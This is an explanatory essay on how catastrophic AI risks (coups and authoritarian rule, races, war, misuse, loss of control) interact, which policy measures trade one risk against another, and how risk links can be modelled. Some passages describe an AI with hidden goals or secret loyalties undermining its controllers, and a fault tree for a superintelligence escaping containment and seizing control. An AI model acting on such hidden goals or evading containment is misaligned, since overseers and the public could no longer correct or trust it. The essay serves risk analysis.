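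People might end up powerless but rich, or both powerless and poor. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms. Chin describes a similar pathway, in which people lose economically viable jobs and then cannot pay for basic needs.

The slow route does not have to end with a dictator, since the state might pursue its own survival instead. But it makes the sudden route easier, because citizens who can no longer strike or withhold taxes have few ways left to resist a coup.

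### Which other risks lead to authoritarian rule?

**Market concentration** makes exclusive access more likely. The rising cost of training the most advanced models may keep smaller competitors out, adding to the advantages of size that Dafoe described. If one company had much better AI than its competitors, the army might have to rely on that company both to design weapons and to check them for hidden loyalties. Amodei, who runs an AI company, notes that the East India Company took on some of the powers of a state, and doubts that governments or companies can safely be trusted with AI without checks on both.

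The trend towards concentration is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and that more than twenty have done so since. Followers can also copy an advance for much less than it cost the leader. Davidson and colleagues still expect concentration, mainly because they think AI will start to speed up its own development. They cite an estimate of a 40 percent chance that fully automating AI research would bring three years' worth of progress within four months, from better software alone. A rival four months behind the leader would then lag by three years' worth of progress.

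**Job loss** contributes by weakening strikes and reducing the tax revenue that comes from ordinary people, though this would require AI to replace a large part of the workforce. It can also cause political turmoil, and Davidson and colleagues cite research that finds a robust connection between instability and coups. Turmoil could come much sooner, because an angry minority can destabilise a country whose economy still depends on human work.

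**Wars and other emergencies** reduce scrutiny. An army that fears defeat may deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has decided whose orders they should refuse, and a president may use emergency powers to put AI throughout the government. A convincing threat of war could have the same effect, so the power shifts that tempt states to attack each other could also endanger democracy in a country that never fights.

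**A secret race** combines several of these pressures. Governments that want to win the race, or to keep AI from terrorists and spies, may put all advanced development into one classified project. Few people would know what the project could do, and its head could demand full access in the name of national security. This could add to the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising AI unless other risks make it necessary, and want any central project to have safeguards against a coup from the start.

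### What might unchecked rulers do?

A ruler who depends on nobody may lose less from a war. In the bargaining example of a rising and a declining state, the declining state narrowly prefers peace when its chance of winning slips from 0.6 to 0.55 and it would lose 1 by fighting. Suppose its leader commands robot soldiers, faces no voters and bears only a fifth of that loss. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 = 5.8 to the leader, while the best peaceful offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.55 × 10 − 0.2) = 5.77, so the leader attacks. The effect is much weaker between nuclear powers, since a dictator with a secure hold on power has much to lose in a nuclear war.

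Fear of permanent dictatorship can also intensify the AI race, which could in turn make authoritarian rule more likely. Partly because of this fear, Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI and to deny advanced chips to their adversaries. Those adversaries may respond by racing harder. If the democracies then move AI development into secret national projects, they increase the danger of a seizure of power at home.

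Seizing power with AI could lead to a loss of control. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter has to trust AI to take over the country and cannot easily use people to monitor it. If the AI had hidden goals, the plotter would already have removed the people most likely to stop it. Even a ruler who took power by ordinary means might develop AI recklessly, because engineers who fear the ruler are less likely to report a fault.

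The most direct consequence of entrenched authoritarian rule is misuse of AI. Davidson and colleagues fear that rulers who no longer needed human support could commit atrocities, and safeguards designed to keep AI from criminals would not stop those rulers.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Police in India, which holds competitive elections, are using AI against protests. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes how the government has used surveillance technology and AI to suppress waves of student protest. *Explained* (Kava and Karunakaran) reports that Delhi's police surveillance network has expanded to include facial recognition and smart glasses at protests, though India has no dedicated law on facial recognition. According to a report cited in the newsletter *The global net* (Anna, 2026), Indian police used facial recognition to arrest people on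 their way to a protest.

If that report is accurate, police have already begun to stop protests in the way Kulveit and colleagues feared. But human officers still made the arrests, and students kept protesting. A public-interest case about police surveillance at a protest also reached the Delhi High Court, so at least one institutional check was still available.

India is not unusual in this respect. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, concludes that democracies and autocracies alike are using technology in ways that erode human rights. The group campaigns against surveillance, so its examples are better evidence that such uses exist than of how common they are.

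In February 2026, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for help with a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and had ChatGPT edit reports on what Chinese officials call "cyber special operations". OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes these operations as a mix of online manipulation and offline coercion of critics at home and abroad.

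The case shows more about the size of the operation than about the power of AI. CyberScoop notes that the evidence comes from a single account. ChatGPT mainly did the work of an office assistant, and it refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). A refusal by one company's model offers limited protection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that such operators may use several models, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

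Broader measures of freedom are getting worse, but AI cannot explain most of the decline. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that global freedom fell for the 20th year in a row in 2025, with political rights and civil liberties deteriorating in 54 countries. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Freedom on the Net 2026*, reports a 16th consecutive annual decline in internet freedom. Both declines began long before AI could hold a conversation, so rulers evidently have other means of repression, though AI may be strengthening the trend.

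Labour's share of income is the most obvious early sign of the slow route. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it had been around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. AI agents did very little paid work in that period, so the figure is only a baseline. A later fall would fit their theory but not confirm it, because monopoly profits or weaker unions could also reduce the share. They therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and other capital. They also want to know how many major business decisions AI makes, because this affects human influence even while wages hold up.

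### Would rulers really become secure?

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI can reliably find a regime's enemies. The ruler must choose a threshold for flagging people as dangerous. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may turn against the regime, while a high one lets real opponents escape. Better engineering does not remove this dilemma, because serious opponents are rare, citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials manipulate the figures.

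The rarity of opponents matters more than it may seem. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 organisers of a revolt:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organisers the system flags | 90% | 40% |
| Share of innocent people it flags | 1% | 0.01% |
| Organisers who escape | 100 | 600 |
| Innocent people under suspicion | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an organiser | About 1% | About 29% |

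The police have to investigate roughly a hundred people to find one organiser at the low threshold, but using the high threshold leaves most organisers free.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that China's government responds to this dilemma by alternating between strictness and leniency. Their example is its zero-Covid policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for nearly three years. In November 2022, protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor. On 7 December, the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

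The protests show that a government with extensive surveillance can still misjudge its people and have to retreat. But the Communist Party stayed in power, and it retreated because public anger and economic strain were hurting it. The dilemma is serious only for a ruler who has to worry about backlash. A ruler with robot soldiers and an automated economy could choose the low threshold and accept 100,000 false suspicions. AI's errors are therefore a good reason to doubt that surveillance alone could keep a regime in power, but they give less reason for doubt if AI also replaces soldiers and workers.

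Rulers may also hesitate to replace human guards with robots, because they would have to trust whoever built and maintains the robots. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe could work against a dictator as easily as against a democracy. This distrust may well delay the automation of armies. However, dictators already take a similar risk with their generals, and a ruler who fears a foreign rival may decide that relying on slow human soldiers is more dangerous.

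AI could also help citizens organise, check government contracts for signs of corruption, or contest unfair fines. Amodei proposes that anyone facing action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own. This right would counter selective enforcement as long as the courts remained independent, but it would do little against a group that kept its best AI secret. Citizens can also succeed without this right. In Bangladesh, a student-led uprising removed a repressive government in August 2024, and the country then recorded the year's largest improvement in internet freedom, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*.

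### Would people notice in time?

The slow route depends on people failing to stop something that happens openly over years. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, political movements and other reactions that would slow or reverse the process. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that the prospect of very advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

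Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that the pressures in each area spill over into the others, so a public that relied on the state to protect jobs would find companies using their growing wealth to influence the state. They also point out that individual companies and countries have reasons to continue even if everyone dislikes the overall result. These arguments explain why resistance would be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail, since workers and voters have won costly reforms against wealthy industries before, including the tobacco industry.

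If Jedlička's objection is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but the future still isn't safe. Davidson and colleagues list social upheaval among the conditions that make coups more likely, and a government could use violent protests against AI to justify emergency powers. By resisting a gradual loss of power, the public could therefore trigger a coup.

Whether resistance succeeds may depend on which jobs AI takes over first. If it replaces office workers long before soldiers and police officers, people who lose their economic power can still protest, and the soldiers and police may refuse to shoot them. If armies automate early, that protection disappears while most people still have jobs, and strikes become the main remaining check.

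## When does reducing one risk raise another?

A government could keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by letting only a few organisations hold it, but those organisations would then be much harder to resist. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei acknowledges such risk trade-offs, describing a "genuine tension between the different dangers" of AI. Four of these trade-offs concern who may hold powerful AI, whom governments may watch, how many rivals should build it, and how fast they should build it.

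A trade-off between two risks may matter little in practice. That depends on how large the new risk is compared with the old one, and on whether a better design avoids the trade-off, as in Wiener's example of safer airbags.

### Restricting or releasing powerful models

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. The MIRI team argues in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that open release of highly capable models would drastically increase the danger from malicious people, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. The team doubts some people's hope that better defences will keep up, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against.

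Restricting access to the best AI creates a different risk, because it could help the few people with access stage a coup. Open release would give courts, journalists and rival companies capable AI they could use to resist. Amodei similarly argues that countries could counter AI-driven drones and cyberattacks only with comparably powerful AI.

The best reply is that people can use a model without possessing it. A company can offer a model to millions through a website, keep the underlying files to itself and block dangerous requests. Anthropic does this with programs that detect and stop output related to biological weapons. These programs add close to 5 percent to the running costs of some models. This arrangement gives the public most of the benefit while giving terrorists less help. But the company still decides who may use the model, and it can keep a better one for itself. Amodei also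 worries that competitors will drop such filters to save money, so the arrangement probably needs legal backing.

Governments can also restrict things other than AI that an attacker needs, such as made-to-order DNA. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu. Requiring companies to screen orders would stop some attackers, whichever AI model they used, without giving anyone control over AI.

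The conflict arises for models that could help substantially with both a weapon and a coup, if no outside control, such as DNA screening, would stop an attack with that weapon. A model too weak to help much with either can safely be released openly.

### Surveillance

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes a general case for closer surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation is almost certain unless governments become far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. His threshold for devastation, quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, or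 something equally bad.

Suppose anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers. No government could confiscate all the glass and metal, so the police would have to catch every attacker while they were still preparing.

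Bostrom imagines a surveillance system in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers watch whatever it flags as suspicious. If the tags cost about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He reaches no conclusion in the paper about whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, and he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He also concedes that the system would mean "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. Waiting to build it until the danger appears may not work, because construction would take years and the warning could be as short as hours or days.

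Tools that help governments trust each other's treaty commitments can also help a dictator keep power. Dafoe lists lie detection and ubiquitous sensors among the technologies that could enable robust totalitarianism. A dictator could identify disloyal officials with the same kind of lie detector used to reassure a foreign government about a treaty.

Domestic surveillance may not reduce the risk of war. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He finds it equally plausible that stronger policing would make such wars more likely or less likely.

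Bostrom's reply to the danger of tyranny is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. For example, a data centre inspector might learn whether a training run broke an agreed limit, but not what the model was for. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is in practice. The weak point is political, because a ruler who controls all of those parties could easily get their permission.

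How serious the conflict is depends mostly on who has to be watched. The MIRI team notes that training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could track without monitoring individual citizens. The team also warns that this could change. If people could train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, enforcing a limit would mean monitoring homes and offices, and an AI treaty would need surveillance much closer to Bostrom's tags.

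### Merging projects or widening a lead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, the leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead. Merging close rivals, or helping the leader pull ahead, therefore allows more caution. Anthropic appeals to a similar idea when it hopes that democracies will secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a "neck-and-neck race" with China. The MIRI team opposes a single US national project but grants that such a project could impose safeguards centrally.

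A larger lead also leaves fewer rivals to check the winner. Suppose the outcome is good only if the AI works safely and the winner does not abuse it, and that the chance of abuse is 10 percent. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.2 gave a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent. Doubling the lead raises the safety level to 0.8. This makes a good outcome more likely as long as the chance of abuse stays below 55 percent, because 0.8 × 0.45 is also 36 percent.

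Accepting more concentrated power to make the race safer is less worthwhile if the race was already fairly safe. With a lead of 0.45, the safety level is 0.9 and the chance of a good outcome is 81 percent. Widening the lead to 0.5 makes the AI completely safe, but it helps only if the chance of abuse stays below 19 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who thinks the race is extremely dangerous can reasonably accept a concentration of power that someone less worried should refuse.

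A lead may also grow by itself. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help build the next, which could make the leader impossible to catch. A lead that a government wanted for only a few years, to give it time to be careful, could then become permanent.

One reply is that rivals are often a poor check. Amodei points out that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people. Foreign competitors help protect a country from conquest but do little to protect citizens from their own government. Independent companies within the country matter more for protecting citizens, since an army can use one supplier to check another. A merger between two American companies and an American lead over China therefore remove different protections.

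In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies instead of a single project. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Each would keep authority over its own affairs, and other countries could join by meeting the standards. This would leave more than one government with advanced AI. But the United States has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so the other members could hardly threaten to expel it. A coalition that pulled ahead quickly would also create the kind of power shift that tempts a declining state to attack.

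### Slowing down alone

If a careful developer pauses, a careless one may overtake it. In his January essay, Amodei applies this to countries. He writes that if every company in the democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and he sees no way to enforce an agreement for them to stop too.

He proposes slowing autocracies first. Democracies would deny them chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, then use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He relies on industry standards and regulation to manage competition between companies within the democracies.

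Slowing down uses up a country's lead. If the democracies are 24 months ahead and take six extra months over each generation of AI, their lead shrinks to six months after three generations and disappears after four, unless the export controls keep widening the gap. The plan also has much in common with racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a racing country has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. Amodei relaxes the first and keeps the second, so China might well regard his moderate slowdown as part of a race.

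The main question is whether a rival's behaviour is fixed. Amodei argues as if it nearly is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find it implausible that an opponent would be certain to. If they are right, slowing down has a smaller downside than Amodei's argument implies, because the rival may slow down too.

AI executives have said they would join a general slowdown. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms. He seems less sure that a joint slowdown is achievable than that it is desirable, which is consistent with his call for one that September.

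Slowing AI development to reduce one risk raises another when a rival is close behind, would do more harm with the lead, and would not slow down in return. But if nobody can control the AI, as the MIRI team expects of superintelligence built soon, a democracy gains very little by building it first.

### Measures that lower several risks at once

**Information security** reduces both misuse and racing, because it keeps stolen models from terrorists and new competitors. Amodei wants the law to require strong protection of the most advanced models, along with regular test break-ins. But security also makes AI projects more secret. The MIRI team observes that deterrence by sabotage would require security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for other states to see a project's progress and disrupt it. Tight security could also hide a plot inside an AI company. Developers can reduce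 the secrecy by protecting the model itself while publishing what it can do.

**Outside audits** let people other than the developer check for dangerous skills, uncontrolled behaviour and hidden loyalties. If every company must have them, none falls behind by complying. But a government that can block a model after a bad audit could use that power to punish its critics. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks he wants governments to require tests for, with safeguards against political favouritism. He would also let authorised private evaluators do the testing, though they might go easy on developers who choose and pay them.

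**Whistleblower protection** is cheap and works best against schemes that need many people. In the earlier example of a coup, a plot with 60 participants stayed secret 55 percent of the time. If legal protection doubles each person's chance of speaking up, the chance of secrecy falls to 30 percent. For a plot with ten participants, it falls only from 90 to 82 percent. The protection becomes less useful as AI replaces staff who might have reported a plot, which is a reason to introduce it early.

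**Verified agreements** remove the main objection to slowing down, because nobody has to do it alone. The MIRI team wants states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, before they decide whether to use it. Governments that doubt AI will escape human control might still want one, since the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and sudden shifts in power. The team admits that a halt would be hard to implement and is not a complete strategy. An international body strong enough to enforce a halt would also be what Bostrom calls a "single point of failure", because if a bad regime captured it, there might be no outside power left to resist.

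### The proposed US ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would combine several of these measures. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

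*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

An advantage of the ban over voluntary restraint is that it would bind every American company, so none would lose to a domestic competitor by obeying. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the ban would apply before other countries signed, and until they did, the United States would be slowing down alone.

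The bill also covers AI well short of superintelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy AI with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so the article concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

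This breadth creates a need for surveillance that a narrower ban might avoid. Anyone who had downloaded a model with a listed trait would possess it, and the police could hardly enforce the law without finding out what people run on their own computers. A ban confined to large data centres would need far less intrusion. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Whether that bill would be less intrusive depends on whether it also covered possession.

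The ban's effect on who holds power is also uncertain. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". It would certainly take power from AI companies, but much of that power would go to a department that decides which advanced AI anyone may deploy. The department's expert board could only advise it, and an independent board with a veto would be a stronger check. The ban would also have to cover the armed forces and intelligence agencies, since otherwise it would give them the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

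### The state laws

New York and Illinois have chosen much milder rules, which take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections. Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

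These laws largely avoid the four conflicts. They let developers choose who may use a model, require no surveillance of citizens, and delay developers too little to give a rival the lead. But they do not force anyone to be careful. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. A fine that small would do little to deter a company competing for billions of dollars, although the publicity might.

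The laws also have gaps. A developer below New York's revenue threshold could openly release a dangerous model without being subject to these duties. And because the laws regulate developers, they do little to stop a government from using AI against its own citizens or starting a war over it.

Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, now considers transparency insufficient and wants binding tests. But he also gives a reason for starting gently, drawn from Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. Under a rigid list of requirements, 95 percent of the compliance effort can easily go to things that matter little, while serious risks go unforeseen. A legislature usually takes much longer to fix this in a law than a company does in its own policy. The Illinois audits look like the most valuable part of the state laws because they could reveal which requirements matter before they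 become compulsory.

### Measures against risks

The table shows the likely direction of each effect. Nobody has measured these effects, so the entries rest on argument. "Either" means the direction depends on the conditions discussed for that measure.

| Measure | Misuse by small groups | Loss of control | AI race | War | Authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting powerful models | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Either | Raises |
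| Open release | Raises | Raises | Raises | Either | Lowers |
| Screening DNA orders | Lowers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Mass surveillance | Lowers | Little effect | Either | Either | Raises |
| Merging projects or widening a lead | Lowers | Either | Lowers at home, may raise abroad | Raises | Raises |
| Slowing down alone | Little effect | Either | Either | Either | Raises if a less democratic rival takes the lead |
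| Information security | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Either | Either |
| Outside audits | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers slightly | Little effect | Lowers if the auditors are independent |
| Whistleblower protection | Lowers slightly | Lowers | Little effect | Little effect | Lowers |
| Verified international agreement | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers | Either |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Lowers | Lowers at home, either abroad | Lowers at home, either abroad | Either | Either |
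| State laws | Lowers slightly | Lowers slightly | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

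## Can the links between risks be measured?

The claim that an AI race raises the risk of war gives the direction of the link but not its size. A government that can adopt only one measure also needs to know the size, because it may have to choose between easing the race and preparing for one of its consequences. Researchers have several methods for describing how risks depend on one another. The simplest needs only a believable account of events, while the most ambitious need probabilities that nobody has yet measured.

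### Pathways and fault trees

Chin rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions and draws a flowchart, or **pathway**, for each risk. Each pathway runs from a hazard (a source of harm) through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model that could help someone make one, the event is the release of a disease, and the consequence is mass death. The pathway for war starts with an AI race, which increases tension between countries until a war breaks out. Chin doesn't specify the event that starts the war, because almost anything could once tension is high.

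Researchers can draw a pathway without statistics if they know enough about each step to explain how it could follow from the one before. Pathways help identify places to intervene. In the biological flowchart, a developer could limit the model's abilities at the start, and health services could limit the outbreak at the end. For war, Chin expects managing relations between countries to help more than changes to AI. But the flowcharts contain no probabilities, and each covers one risk, although Chin acknowledges that real risks are connected.

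To build a **fault tree**, engineers start with a disaster and work backwards, asking at each level whether several causes must occur together (an AND gate) or any one is enough (an OR gate). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, traces the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a superintelligent AI seizing control from humanity. Near the top of the tree are six conditions that must all hold, so in this model preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Three conditions give the AI its power: self-improving AI can reach superintelligence, someone builds the AI that starts the process, and containment fails. The other three make it dangerous: people fail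 to give it safe goals, it does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

To calculate the chance of catastrophe from the tree, an analyst needs to know how probable each condition is and how often the conditions occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that four of the conditions are certain, that containment fails with probability 0.2, and that attempts to make the goals safe also fail with probability 0.2. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But a company in a hurry may do both jobs badly. If the two failures always happened together, the chance would be 0.2, five times as high.

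Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of them highly uncertain. Each fault tree also leads to only one disaster, so showing a link between two disasters requires drawing both trees and finding a condition they share.

### A worked example with a Bayesian network

A **Bayesian network** is a diagram that can include several disasters at once. Each circle stands for something uncertain, such as whether a race happens. Each arrow runs from a condition to something that depends on it. Every circle has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of the conditions whose arrows point to it.

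A very small network has three circles: a race, loss of control and war. All the numbers in this example are invented. The chance of a race is 0.5. Loss of control and war each have a probability of 0.10 if there is a race and 0.02 if there is not, and they are otherwise independent. Then:

- Loss of control has a probability of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06, and so does war.
- Both happen with probability 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0052.
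- At least one happens with probability 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.0052, or about 0.115.

If the two risks were unrelated but still had a probability of 0.06 each, both disasters would happen with probability 0.0036, and at least one with probability 0.116. The shared cause makes it 44 percent more likely that both happen. It slightly lowers the chance of at least one, because the two disasters happen together more often.

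The shared cause matters much more as a place to intervene. Suppose that a treaty cuts the chance of a race to 0.1 and changes nothing else:

| | Race has probability 0.5 | Race has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| War | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| Both | 0.0052 | 0.0014 |
| At least one | 0.115 | 0.055 |

The treaty halves the chance of at least one disaster. A perfect defence against war would reduce that chance slightly less, because it would leave the probability of loss of control at 0.06. The network can also include a risk trade-off. If the treaty created a separate risk of lasting dictatorship, that risk would cancel the whole gain if its probability were a little over 0.06.

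The two disasters are linked here only through their shared cause, like the heat deaths and the failed harvest in Russia. Learning that a war had broken out should raise the estimated probability of loss of control from 6 percent to almost 9 percent (0.0052 ÷ 0.06), but only because the war is a sign that there was probably a race.

The treaty works in the example because the race causes the disasters. If hostility between two countries caused both the race and the war, a treaty that stopped the race but left the hostility in place might not make war less likely. Both causal explanations fit the same correlation, so data on how often races and wars coincide could not show which is right.

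### Larger networks

Realistic networks need far more than five numbers. A circle with three yes-or-no conditions pointing to it needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains that researchers also have to choose the variables, decide where the arrows go and check the finished model's accuracy.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate. The project started from a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then drew on a literature review and conversations with experts. Its map covers how people might build highly capable AI, how suddenly the AI might improve, whether trained systems might develop goals of their own, and how much safety research could help. The map links these questions to scenarios in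 which people lose control of AI. The project's software can take in probabilities, but the project mainly maps one risk and its causes. A government could not use it to estimate how much a war or a dictatorship would change that risk.

Researchers have made the most progress in quantifying risk in cybersecurity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models each attack scenario as a Bayesian network. According to Jackson and colleagues, this work estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often each step succeeds and how much damage they do. The researchers asked experts what AI models' scores on two tests of hacking skill would mean for real attacks. They also tried using language models in place of the experts. This is much cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the technology being assessed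 would supply the estimates.

Most models of AI risk treat their probabilities as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

Feedback loops are another difficulty. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show a race that increases fear of a rival while that fear speeds up the race. A modeller can get around this by representing each year separately, so that fear in 2027 affects the race in 2028, which affects fear in 2029. But each extra year adds more probabilities to estimate.

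Jackson and colleagues limit their research agenda to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and parts of loss of control, which leaves out great-power war and authoritarian rule. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) notes that current methods often analyse each route to harm separately, and calls for network models that show how risks combine and amplify one another. So the best quantitative work covers steps within a single risk, and there is much less quantitative work on the links between risks.

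### Copulas

A **copula** is a mathematical function that describes how risks move together, but not why. The modeller first estimates each risk separately, then chooses a copula to combine them. An insurer might do this with floods and windstorms, using decades of claims to find out how often a bad year for one is also a bad year for the other.

The probability of each risk alone doesn't determine how likely the risks are to occur together. If loss of control and war each have a probability of 0.06, the probability of both could be anything from 0, if they never coincide, to 0.06, if they always do. The probability of at least one then ranges from 0.12 down to 0.06. A copula, which describes how the risks depend on one another, fixes a value in each range.

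Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest using copulas to model failures that tend to coincide, such as many AI agents going wrong together. They caution that the right copula can be hard to select. Two copulas may give similar estimates for ordinary conditions but different estimates of how often the worst outcomes coincide, which matters most here. Choosing between them requires data from many past cases, and there is no record of repeated AI races from which to estimate how often war and loss of control occur together.

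A copula also cannot be used to predict the effect of a treaty. It could reproduce the 0.0052 in the worked example exactly, but it does not include the race as a variable, so it gives no reason to expect both risks to fall when the race ends.

| Method | How it describes a link | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | One step leads to the next | Knowledge of how each step could happen | No probabilities |
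| Fault tree | Causes combine to produce a disaster | A probability for each cause, and for causes that fail together | One disaster per tree |
| Bayesian network | Conditions change the probability of several outcomes | A probability for every combination of conditions | No loops, unless the modeller divides them into time steps |
| Copula | Risks coincide more or less often than chance | Many past observations of the risks together | No causes |

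### When can risks be added?

Whether the risks in a catalogue can be added to give a total depends on how they are measured. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) shows that *expected losses* can be added even when the risks are linked. An expected loss is the average loss over all possible outcomes, including those in which nothing happens. If a war has a probability of 0.06 and would kill 100 million people, the expected loss is 6 million lives. If loss of control has the same probability and would kill 500 million, its expected loss is 30 million. The total is 36 million, whether or not the two share a cause.

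Adding up the losses from different risks works only if all the losses are in the same units and cover the same period, and if nobody counts a death twice. Using the same units is difficult for catalogues that include dictatorship, because someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as a generation without freedom. One risk can also change the losses from another. For example, a war might destroy the institutions that would have contained a loss of control of AI, so an estimate of 500 million deaths from loss of control that assumed peace would be too low.

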